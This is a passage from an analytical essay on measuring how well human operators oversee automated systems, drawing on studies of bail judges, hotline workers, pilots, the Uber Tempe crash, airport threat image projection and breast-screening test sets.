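Even if the AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time for a doctor to lose a skill. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and the researchers argue that doctors this experienced are unlikely to change much in that time. They use this argument to dismiss other gradual changes in skill, but it applies equally to gradual deskilling. The explanation they propose is closer to a loss of effort, in which people who rely on a decision aid become less motivated, focused and responsible when they decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their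 eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI support.

The difference matters for the remedy. In Gan and Gan's model of skill loss, the remedy is training and practice. A doctor who still has the skill but has stopped looking carefully may instead need, for example, regular feedback on what she finds when the AI is off. Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book about AI in health care, told Scientific American that the findings suggest even highly skilled professionals might get worse at their work as they come to depend on AI. One quarter's data from four centres can't support a much stronger claim. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work for a period with the AI and a period without it, in random order.

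The harm to patients is also unclear. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). Advanced adenomas are rare enough that the study could easily have missed a modest change.

The researchers collected the data from examination records between April and October 2022, after the period had ended. A centre that tracked its doctors' unaided results every month would have had the figures sooner, but it could not have distinguished a fall of 6 points from chance. With about 200 examinations before and 160 after, its estimate of the change would have had a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Tracking a single doctor would have been far less informative.

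### Judges who overrule a risk score

When American police arrest someone, a judge often has to decide whether to release the defendant before trial. In many places, the judge first sees a score from an algorithm that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or get arrested again. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined how well judges do when they overrule the algorithm. The study used 37,855 cases that 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city decided between October 2016 and March 2020.

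The judges overruled the algorithm in 18 per cent of cases, or roughly 6,800 times. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining.

Those decisions are hard to evaluate because a judge who releases fewer people will see less misconduct whether or not she chooses them well. The researchers therefore compare her with the algorithm at her own release rate. This separates her leniency from her ability to distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk defendants, just as d′ separates a claims officer's sensitivity from her cut-off.

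The harder problem is that nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court or get arrested. The algorithm would also have released 80, those with the lowest scores. Seventy people are on both lists, and nine of them misbehave. The judge detains the other ten people on the algorithm's list and instead releases ten with higher scores, three of whom misbehave. Her overrides are an improvement only if more than three of the ten low-scoring people she detained would have misbehaved, which nobody can observe because they were in jail.

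Angelova and colleagues fill this gap with other judges' decisions. The court assigns judges by rotating shift, so defendants arrested at the same time and place get a judge more or less at random, and each judge sees a similar mix of people. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers measure how misconduct among low-scoring defendants varies with the share of them a judge releases, then estimate how much misconduct there would be if a judge released them all. They repeat this for different score cut-offs to get an algorithmic benchmark for every judge's release rate.

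In one study, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the remaining 10 per cent did better. On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better by overruling the algorithm at random.

The better judges resembled the others in age, politics, years of experience and leniency, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also overruled the algorithm about as often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have:

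- The weaker judges gave too much weight to details that predict little, such as an address in another state, and too little to aggravating factors that predict a lot.
- They set cash bail more often. The better judges more often imposed conditions such as treatment for addiction or counselling.
- They overreacted to shocking cases. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants who had nothing to do with it.
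- In a survey, they ranked demographic factors such as race as far more important than the better judges did. The better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to monitor operators by counting their overrides, because a court could not use the count to tell good judges from bad ones. AM Best's analyst wanted insurers to give an example of a person challenging the result, and that evidence has the same problem. Nearly all of these judges could have supplied dozens of examples, and for most of the judges those overrides would have been mistakes.

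The 90 per cent figure depends on the estimation method. If the researchers had ignored the near-random assignment and simply assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 per cent. But their results hold up under several other ways of extending the data and several definitions of misconduct. A weakness of the misconduct measure is that it counts new arrests, and an arrest is not the same as a crime.

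The judges' working conditions were also poor. They usually decided from a written report before hearing from the defendant or either lawyer, and the hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. More of them might have beaten the algorithm with better information. This is worth testing before anyone concludes that the judges lack the ability to beat it.

Two findings show that judges' behaviour can easily change without becoming more accurate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. Voters are crude monitors because they see notorious cases rather than error rates, so this finding provides little evidence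 about scrutiny based on good measurements. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes evidence that adding a recommendation to a risk prediction changed judges' bail decisions even though the prediction stayed the same.

### Call workers and a broken score

Operators have also corrected a faulty tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes an example from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show the wrong score for some families. The researchers later calculated the correct scores, which let them identify the wrong ones.

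The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Nobody had told them which scores were faulty. They probably noticed that the score did not fit the caller's account and the other records they had.

The fault accidentally planted wrong scores among real cases, much as a deliberate test would, which makes the evidence unusually good for a field study. But it doesn't show how well the workers would handle other kinds of error. A data fault can produce a score that plainly clashes with the rest of the file, whereas the facts that mislead a working model on a difficult case may well mislead the person too.

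The two studies are compatible, because the same person could easily do worse than an algorithm that works properly, as the judges did, and improve on one that is partly broken, as the call workers did. An organisation that removed its operators because they do worse than the model when it is working might lose its only protection if the model breaks. The judges' results don't show how they would have coped with a fault.

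### How often pilots fly by hand

Both studies relied on records that let researchers judge people's decisions later. The aviation regulator had not collected equivalent records for manual flying, although it was already worried about pilots' skills.

Members of Congress requested the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's audit *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) amid concern over accidents such as that of Asiana Airlines flight 214. The plane crashed short of a San Francisco runway in July 2013 after its crew misunderstood the automation and let the aircraft slow down too much. The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines, only two of which had analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot. Senior officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that pilots use automation 90 per cent of the time, but said that no industry-wide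 analysis supported the number.

Two airlines discouraged their pilots from flying by hand in normal conditions. One told them to use "the highest level of automation" and to fly manually only in low-threat environments, which its managers said its pilots rarely if ever encountered. The FAA had already encouraged airlines to provide more manual practice but had not checked whether any of them did.

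The tests that pilots had to pass did not reliably show how well they could fly without automation. Airlines could let pilots use varying levels of automation during the tests, and one pilot who conducts evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most candidates turn on the autopilot as soon as they can, to reduce the chance of a mistake. The test then measures the combined performance of the pilot and the autopilot. Testing a claims officer only while the AI is working has the same problem.

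Pilots' own accounts of flying by hand were not enough to establish their manual skill. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80 per cent of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When the pilots flew using only basic instruments, their average scores for different manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the 4 that the FAA's standard required.

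*Pilot monitoring*, which means watching the flight path, the automation and the other pilot, is the part of a pilot's job most like checking an AI. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans that auditors from the Office of Inspector General reviewed specifically mentioned it. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess it beyond listening for the phrases that pilots call out to each other. The auditors reported that experts had other methods, such as measuring whether a pilot detects a changed autopilot setting or a deviation from the flight path. They recommended that the FAA define metrics for airlines to use. The FAA agreed to describe pilots' monitoring duties but rejected metrics as the basis for training, and the auditors left the recommendation open.

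The audit describes conditions in early 2016, before new training rules took effect. The auditors did not measure whether pilots were getting worse, but they showed that the FAA would have had trouble finding out.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car fitted with the company's own automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

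The car was travelling at 45 miles per hour when its sensors detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it never predicted her path correctly. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, it determined that a collision was imminent, but by then it could not avoid one within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if doing so would only reduce the force of a crash, and to leave such emergencies to the human operator.

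A camera inside the car recorded the operator looking down, towards the place where she had put her phone, from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. Records from the content providers indicate that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her bag and that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction around that time.

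Uber's operator appeared well prepared. She had completed three weeks of training, including practice with motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians, and trainees had to pass a written test and a driving test. She had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had never disciplined her, and it had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative rather than how well she watched the road.

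Uber also had a camera pointed at the operator and could check the recordings. Managers said they spot-checked them, but infrequently and usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber fired nine and gave the other nine extra training, although it classed using a phone while driving as an offence that led to dismissal. NTSB investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at recordings of this operator before the crash.

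Uber therefore had several elements of a system for monitoring its drivers: a rule, a test before the job began, a response to violations and continuous recording. But hardly anyone watched the recordings, so the response depended on a colleague reporting the violation. The colleague most likely to do so was the second person in each car, who logged events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017, five months before the crash, Uber removed that person so that it could put more cars on the road. It gave the logging to the driver, with a tablet to make it simpler.

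The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

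Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018 with many changes.

| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Checks on attention | Occasional review of recordings | A chime if the driver looks away for several seconds, and a report to her supervisor |
| Driving time | Up to 10 hours, with a break after at most 4.5 | Up to 4 hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a break after 2 |
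| Volvo's own emergency braking | Off in autonomous mode | On |
| Uber's emergency braking | Only if it could prevent the crash | Also to reduce the force of a crash |
| Top speed in testing | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Responsibility for safety | Head of operations | Separate safety department |

Only the measure in the second row monitors the driver. The others change her working conditions, the machine or the organisation. Uber introduced the measures together, so nobody can say how much any one of them helped. The chime responds to where the driver is looking, but a driver can look straight at the road without noticing what is on it.

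### From one crash to a rate

An accident report is very good evidence of how a failure happens. The Tempe investigation shows, almost second by second, how a trained operator with a clean record can stop watching a system that usually works, and how that lapse becomes fatal when the software fails at the same moment. It also shows how a company can record such a lapse without noticing it. A company that calls a similar arrangement safe has to explain why the same thing won't happen there.

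Investigators examined this trip because somebody died, so their findings do not show how often operators stop watching. Other operators may have watched television on hundreds of trips without incident, or on almost none.

The same problem affects collections of accidents. The aviation auditors cite a 1994 NTSB study that found errors in pilot monitoring in 31 of 37 airline accidents. Whether this shows that such errors are dangerous depends on how common they are on flights that land safely. If crews make one on 40 per cent of all flights, a flight with an error is nearly eight times as likely to end in an accident as a flight without one. If they make one on 80 per cent, it is only about 1.3 times as likely. The accident files do not show which rate is closer to the truth.

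Hindsight adds another difficulty, because an investigator knows which six seconds of the trip mattered and the operator did not. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the car towards the site at 5 miles per hour and could see a colleague standing in for the pedestrian from 637 feet away. The test shows that the pedestrian was visible, but it is much weaker evidence of when an ordinary driver at 45 miles per hour would have noticed her, because the officer knew that someone would be there.

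The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. That is probably right, but the same is true of other safeguards. In simulations, Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber's system had switched off, avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Yet the statement of probable cause puts the operator's phone first and does not mention the disabled brake by name. The NTSB says that it does not assign fault or blame, and it criticises the decision about the brake elsewhere in its findings. But many readers will see only the statement and conclude that the crash happened because one employee behaved badly.

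The operator broke a clear rule, but the same report calls prolonged visual distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If the effect is typical, replacing her with another operator under the same conditions would have reduced the risk by less than the report's probable cause implies. How much less depends on how often her colleagues did the same thing.

Uber could have estimated the share of trips on which operators used a phone by reviewing a random sample of the recordings it already had. If managers had watched 200 randomly chosen trips and seen a phone in use on ten of them, they could have put the share at between about 3 and 9 per cent, without needing to know any operator's name. The 18 violations that managers did find can't be used for this estimate, because most of the checks followed a report and nobody recorded how many checks found nothing.

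## Programmes that already score operators

Uber rarely reviewed the recordings it needed to measure its operators. Airports do much more to measure their *screeners*, the security officers who inspect X-ray images of luggage. Real bombs turn up at checkpoints too rarely to show which screeners can spot them, so many airports insert fictional threats into scans of real bags and keep a score for each screener.

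### Fictional threats in real bags

The technique is called *threat image projection*, or TIP. The system holds a library of X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items. While a screener works, the software picks an image at random and merges it into the scan of a passenger's bag at a random position. Airports typically do this to 1–4 per cent of bags.

If the screener suspects a prohibited item, she presses a button, and the system immediately shows her whether the item was fictional. If it was, she inspects the bag again without it. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. When she lets a fictional item through, the system shows her that she missed it. The system records every hit and miss on these seeded cases under her login. Her *hit rate* is a detection rate, the share of fictional items she caught.

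*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of these records from a European airport. The data covered 1,199,838 projected images and 728 screeners, who knew the system was scoring them. The airport projected threats onto about 2.9 per cent of bags. Its X-ray machines had no automated explosive detection, so screeners judged each image without advice from software. The study therefore shows how well seeded cases can measure people's performance, but not how people respond to an AI's recommendation.

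### What EU law requires

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), in the version on Gibraltar's statute book, requires screeners who operate X-ray equipment to pass a standardised image test before they start and to recertify at least every three years. Each screener must also be evaluated every six months and given the results, and later training must address any weaknesses found.

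The threat image projection (TIP) system must not give the screener any hint that a fictional threat is coming, and it must be able to store her results for at least 12 months. The national authority must regularly check that the projections are realistic and the image libraries are up to date. An airport can use TIP in place of the usual six hours of image training every six months, but only if its library has at least 6,000 images and the screeners spend at least a third of their working hours on the equipment. The airport in the 2025 study had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, so its TIP system could measure screeners' performance but presumably not replace their training.

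According to Buser and colleagues, the EU prescribes additional training for a screener whose hit rate falls below a threshold. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) adds that at many airports the screener may resume screening only after passing an image test. The regulation's points on training and threat image projection (TIP) give no figure for the threshold and leave further technical details of TIP to a separate decision. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

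Screeners at such an airport are monitored components in the full sense because they have a required hit rate, an initial test, continuing measurement on the job, a threshold, and a planned response when someone falls below it. Unlike reactor operators, who are tested yearly, screeners don't know when the next fictional gun will appear.

The same body of law also requires equipment tests. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025), airports must test each machine when they install it, and then often enough to notice fairly quickly if it detects less than it used to. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) extends testing to explosive-detection dogs, whose handlers must measure the dogs' detection at random times on duty. Airports were already giving people, machines and dogs tests suited to each before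 Hardoon made his proposal, which is the milder reading of what he proposed.

The 2025 amendment loosened one requirement for recertifying X-ray operators. Recertification used to include an evaluation of their job performance, but since January 2026 the national authority can accept a practical test instead. The six-monthly evaluation remains in place.

### How many images it takes to score one person

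Two equally good screeners can have different hit rates because one had to find a pistol in a nearly empty tray and the other had to find part of a bomb under a laptop. *Reliability* is the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences between them. A reliability of 0.7 means that 30 per cent of the variation is luck.

Buser and colleagues estimated the reliability of screeners' hit rates by splitting each screener's images into two comparable halves, calculating a hit rate for each half, and checking how closely the two agreed across all the screeners. They repeated the split 10,000 times and averaged the results. With about 100 images per screener, reliability was roughly 0.7, as long as the images were hard enough to keep the average hit rate below 90 per cent.

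The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test:

r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the existing test, and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. Solving for k gives

k = r₂(1 − r₁) / (r₁(1 − r₂))

To get from 0.7 to 0.8, k must be (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.2), or about 1.71, so a test of 100 images has to grow to about 171. To reach 0.9, k must be (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.1), or about 3.86, so the test needs about 386 images. The formula fitted the researchers' data well.

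The table gives these round figures, along with what Buser and colleagues found in the first and last of the eight half-years they studied.

| Reliability | Images needed, if 100 give 0.7 | Bags screened to see that many | Images needed, first half-year | Screeners who saw too few | Images needed, last half-year | Screeners who saw too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | about 3,450 | 93 | 16% | 189 | 53% |
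| 0.8 | 171 | about 5,900 | 159 | 25% | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 386 | about 13,300 | 357 | 52% | 728 | 100% |

A reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups, for instance to test whether screeners do better with new equipment, because individual luck mostly cancels out in a group's average. For decisions about one person, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

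Suppose, for example, that the pass mark is 75 per cent and a screener's true hit rate is 80 per cent. On a test of 100 images, she has about a 9 per cent chance of failing through bad luck. An airport with 500 screeners exactly like her would unnecessarily send roughly 45 of them for retraining every half-year. With 386 images each, it would send about four. The shorter test also lets more weak screeners through. A screener with a true hit rate of 70 per cent would pass the 100-image test about 16 per cent of the time, but the 386-image test less than 2 per cent of the time.

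The airport's screeners saw an average of 345 fictional threats per half-year. By the last half-year, more than four-fifths of the screeners had seen too few to reach a reliability of 0.8, and none had seen enough for 0.9. EU law nevertheless requires an individual evaluation every six months. An airport in this position could base decisions about individuals on a longer period, project more threats, or use harder images.

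The number of images needed doubled in four years because the average hit rate rose, which left less room for screeners to differ from one another. Screeners may have become better at the job or started to recognise the images, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell which. A screener who saw the average number of images in all four years would have seen about 2,760. The libraries contained about 2,000 at any time, with four views of each item, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of them every year, so she would have seen many of the same weapons several times.

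Scores with low reliability can still be useful, because reliability measures how well the scores rank people. If every screener catches about 95 per cent of fictional threats, the scores can't rank them well, but ranking them also matters less. A screener who catches 95 out of 100 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 89 to 98 per cent, which is enough to show that she meets a requirement of 80 per cent, however similar her colleagues are. An employer that only wants to enforce a minimum should look at this interval as well as the reliability.

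### Whether the score predicts finding a real weapon

A test can be reliable without being *valid*, that is, without measuring what it is supposed to measure. For example, TIP could consistently rank screeners by how well they spot badly pasted pictures.

To check this, Buser and colleagues used the airport's *covert tests*, in which auditors try to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79 per cent of these items. For each test, the researchers took the screener's hit rate on fictional threats from the half-year before and the half-year after. They adjusted for the type of item, the checkpoint, the type of machine and the difficulty of the test.

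Screeners with better TIP scores caught more real items. A screener whose hit rate was one standard deviation higher had about 1.46 times the odds of passing a covert test. (The text of the results section gives 1.48, but the coefficient in its table works out at 1.46.) Given the average pass rate of 79 per cent, this corresponds to about 85 per cent for a screener one standard deviation above the mean and 72 per cent for a screener one below. The difference would matter to an airport, but it leaves a lot of overlap between good and bad screeners.

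The paper is inconsistent about its sample size. The abstract gives 1,184 covert tests from 474 screeners, the sample description gives 1,194 tests from 474 screeners, and the analysis gives 1,184 tests from 468. Ten tests could hardly change the result. The discrepancy is larger in the breakdown by weapon type, which adds up to 1,483.

Some of the TIP scores came from after the covert test, so "predicted" also slightly overstates the result. If screeners who failed the test then received extra training, their later scores would rise, and the true relationship would be stronger than the estimate. A study that used only earlier scores would show more directly how well an airport could predict covert test results from TIP scores.

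The difficulty of the test mattered much more than the screener's score. The odds of finding the item were about 88 per cent lower in the most complex covert tests than in the least complex. A screener's score would have to be more than five standard deviations higher to offset that. The airport's quality control team reviewed each test's difficulty after learning the result, which may have exaggerated the effect, since a missed item tends to look harder in hindsight. The checkpoint also made a large difference, with the odds of success at the transfer checkpoint nearly four times those at the checkpoint used for comparison.

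Screeners in the analysis averaged only two or three covert tests each in four years. If an airport ranked its staff by those results, the ranking would mostly reflect which bags they happened to get. Seeded images are less realistic, but each screener sees enough of them for an airport to learn something about that person's performance.

Earlier evidence was mixed. Buser and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe that found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP and covert-test results in one data set and none in another. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), Hofer and Schwaninger found TIP scores reliable for checked luggage but not for cabin bags, where reliability was at most 0.58. Their explanations included very high hit rates for cabin bags, which were also a problem at the airport in the 2025 study. They advised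 airports to combine many results before judging an individual and to use a large library of representative threats.

### Images that look fake

A projected gun can look wrong in ways that a real one wouldn't. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 cabin-baggage screeners at a European airport to judge 600 TIP images from the airport's X-ray machines. About 24 per cent of the images contained a visible flaw, such as a threat that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to neatly packed belongings. About 26 per cent showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. In total, 34 per cent had at least one of these problems.

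Screeners judged 8 per cent of the images unrealistic when the software had placed the threat in a bag or suitcase, compared with 65 per cent when it had placed the threat among loose items in a tray. An airport could therefore make the test more realistic by projecting more threats into bags, but it would still need some in trays, or screeners might stop looking at trays carefully.

The raters had rarely or never seen a real bomb on their screens, so they may have missed some flaws and imagined others. But the result fits the finding that screeners caught a larger share of fictional threats than of real items in covert tests. A screener with a TIP score of 90 per cent would not necessarily catch 90 per cent of real weapons. TIP scores are more trustworthy for comparing screeners, or for tracking the same screeners over time.

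The feedback can also mislead screeners. Nearly every weapon a screener sees at work is fictional. If she spots something suspicious and the system reports that it projected nothing, she may conclude that the bag is harmless, even though she would get the same message for a real bomb. Buser and colleagues give this as one reason to keep running covert tests, which remind screeners that a weapon on the screen may be real.

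### Alarms that nobody counts

The scores in the 2025 study include only hits and misses, so a screener can raise her score just by flagging bags more readily. This slows the checkpoint because each suspicious bag needs a second search, typically by hand and with a test for explosives, as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains.

The airport's system counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected. But many of those bags broke some other rule, for instance by containing a large bottle of liquid or a laptop that the passenger should have taken out. Screeners were right to reject them, so the count is not a false-alarm rate.

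Some systems avoid this by showing complete, pre-recorded images of bags, including harmless ones. Staff can check these images for flaws beforehand, and the system can count how often a screener rejects a bag known to be safe. This works only where screeners can't see the real bags, as with checked luggage. At a cabin checkpoint, they would notice that the bag on the screen was not on the belt.

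Even accurate scores do little good if nobody uses them. In May 2016, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that screens American air passengers. Some airports had not submitted the required test data on their screeners for the fiscal years 2009 to 2014, and officials said they did not systematically analyse the results for national trends. The TSA had also found the pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes unreliable. GAO traced the missing TIP data to software compatibility problems and the lack of automatic uploading, which meant that the TSA could make only limited use of the data to improve training.

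### Breast-screening test sets

British breast screening instead uses PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening), which sends sets of difficult mammograms (breast X-rays) to the specialists who read them for the National Health Service. Each set has 60 cases, and biopsies or later examinations have established which of them show cancer. Readers mark which cases they would call back for further tests, then compare their answers with the confirmed diagnoses and with their colleagues' results. Because the sets include healthy women, the scheme measures false alarms as well as detection.

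PERFORMS can also score an AI in the same way. Chen, Taib and colleagues (2023, *Radiology*) ran a commercial AI on two PERFORMS sets that 552 human readers had already completed. At the developer's suggested cut-off, the AI detected 84 per cent of cancers, compared with an average of 90 per cent for the readers. Its false-alarm rate was 11 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the readers.

These rates give a d′ of about 2.2 for the AI and 2.0 for the readers, so the two were about equally good at telling cancer from healthy tissue. They differed mainly in their threshold for calling a woman back. The difference in detection could be due to chance, and the sets were too small to prove that the two were equivalent.

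This programme is the closest of the three to Hardoon's ideal of applying the same test to a person and a machine, but it tests them separately. A reader who scores 90 per cent alone might score higher or lower once the AI has marked the image, as the radiology experiments showed, so a hospital that uses reader and AI together would have to test the combination.

Test sets also differ from ordinary work because readers know they are being tested and cancers are common in the sets, whereas in routine screening fewer than one woman in a hundred has one. Because of the low-prevalence effect, a reader's score is probably a better measure of her ability to recognise a cancer than of whether she would notice one at the end of a long, uneventful session. TIP, by contrast, tests screeners during their normal work, but its images are sometimes unconvincing.

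### Cameras that watch drivers

The in-car warnings that Hardoon takes as his model for fatigue monitoring measure something quite different from a detection rate.

Under the EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019, new cars must have a system that warns drowsy drivers, and since July 2026 all new cars must also warn distracted ones. The distraction warning typically relies on a camera that follows the driver's gaze. At 50 kilometres per hour or more, the system must warn a driver who looks away from the road, for example down at a phone, for more than about 3.5 seconds.

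The warning, like the chime in Uber's cars, responds only to where the driver looks. Similarly, a company that recorded only its claims officers' eye movements would learn whether they looked at the policy but not whether they understood it.

In one respect the law goes directly against scoring. Under the regulation, these systems may keep only the data they need for the warning, must delete it immediately after processing, and may not make it available to third parties. The car can therefore give a set response to a lapse, but it can't build up a record or lasting score of the driver. Uber's revised system, by contrast, also reported lapses to the operator's supervisor. An employer's choice between these approaches matters a great deal to the driver, even though both may use the same camera.

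Evidence on the effect of these warnings is harder to interpret than a hit rate. The number of warnings could fall because drivers pay more attention, or because they have learned to face forwards while thinking about something else. An employer would have to measure mistakes separately to find out whether the cameras prevent them.

### Which operators could be scored this way

Airport screening is unusually well suited to scoring operators. A screener makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, the airport knows whether each projected threat is there, and most of the projected threats look real enough. Only a few operators who check an AI's work do so under similar conditions.

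A claims officer such as Nemo's comes close. If she handles 200 claims a day and the insurer seeds 2.9 per cent of them, she sees about six seeded claims a day, reaching 100 in about 17 working days and 386 in about 67. Those totals might not give the insurer the same reliability as they gave the airport, because claims officers may differ from one another by more or less than screeners do. The insurer could check the reliability by splitting its own results into halves.

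In some ways her work is easier to seed with test cases than a cabin checkpoint. She doesn't see the customer in person, so the insurer can give her a completely invented claim. It can also include claims with correct recommendations to measure false alarms. It can reuse the AI's own past mistakes, which avoids the flaws of a badly pasted gun image. However, a library of past mistakes would contain only those that somebody had already caught. To include the kinds that usually get past everyone, the insurer would have to re-examine a random sample of approved claims in detail. It would also need a safeguard to stop seeded claims from being paid, much as the screener looks at the bag again after the fictional weapon disappears.

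Bail decisions don't meet the second condition, because nobody can write a case file with a known right answer. Even an experienced panel would disagree about whether the defendant should go free. A court could still test whether judges notice a broken risk score by planting one that clearly contradicted the file, as the technical fault in Allegheny County did by accident. This narrower test would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether judges' other decisions to overrule the algorithm are any good.

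An employer can check whether a driver supervising an automated car responded correctly, but it cannot seed realistic test cases into her work, because nobody can put a fictional pedestrian in front of a moving car in ordinary traffic. It has to test her in a simulator or on a closed track, where she knows that something is about to happen.

Some people make only a few large decisions. A manager who approves ten major changes a year, all planned by an AI agent, would need a decade to see 100 cases, even if every one were a test. No formula can produce a reliable personal score from so few cases. Her employer could pool results from many managers doing similar work, or give her a set of prepared cases in a single afternoon, as PERFORMS does, and accept that she will be more alert than usual.

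## The objection that human behaviour is not a system property

Too few cases and unrealistic tests are practical obstacles to scoring an operator, but some critics object in principle that a person isn't the kind of thing that has a measurable failure rate. They make five separate arguments. Errors may come from the situation instead of the person. People may change when someone measures them. The errors that matter may be too rare to count. The decision may have no right answer. Finally, a person is an agent who is accountable for her actions. A reader can accept some of these arguments and reject others, and they have very different consequences for monitoring.

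### Errors that come from the situation

The safety researchers Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Sidney Dekker have long argued that "human error" explains very little. In their view, workers constantly adapt to incomplete instructions, conflicting goals and lack of time. The same adaptations usually succeed and occasionally lead to an accident, and investigators call them errors only once they know the outcome. Dekker treats an error as a symptom of trouble deeper in the system. If they are right, a claims officer has no error rate of her own, because any rate would change with her queue, her screen and the claims she gets.

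Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, agree that the label "human error" tends to hide the underlying causes. In their example, the US road safety agency assigned the "critical reason" for 94 per cent of crashes to drivers, and others turned this into the claim that human error causes 94 per cent of serious accidents. The critical reason is often just the last failure in a chain of events, and the agency had warned readers not to treat it as the cause.

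Engineers who assess the risk of nuclear power stations nevertheless put numbers on human failure. Their field, *human reliability analysis*, estimates the probability that people will fail at a defined task under stated conditions. Many of its methods follow roughly these steps:

1. Define the failure exactly, for example that the crew does not close a certain valve within five minutes.
2. Split the task into diagnosis (working out what is wrong) and execution (doing something about it), and sometimes into smaller parts.
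3. Take a basic error probability for each part from the method's tables.
4. Adjust it for *performance-shaping factors*, such as the time available, stress, training, the complexity of the task and the quality of the displays.
5. Combine the parts, and raise the probability if an earlier failure makes this one more likely.

As an invented example, suppose a crew has a basic 1 per cent chance of misdiagnosing a fault. A misleading gauge multiplies this by 10 and a complex situation by 5, which gives 50 per cent. Carrying out the right action has a 0.1 per cent chance of error, so the total chance of error is about 50.1 per cent. If poor written procedures multiplied the chance of misdiagnosis by another 5, the result would be an impossible 250 per cent. SPAR-H, a method that US regulators use, avoids this by multiplying the odds instead of the probability when three or more conditions are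 unfavourable. Odds of 1 to 99 then become 250 to 99, or a probability of about 72 per cent.

Other methods rely less on multipliers. In these, analysts write detailed scenarios of how a crew could go wrong, and experts judge how likely each one is.

Human reliability analysis therefore already accepts that error depends on the situation. Hollnagel himself devised one of the methods, CREAM, before he moved away from this approach. The disagreement is about whether anyone can calculate *how* error depends on the situation, and researchers have tested that.

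### Predictions compared with reactor crews

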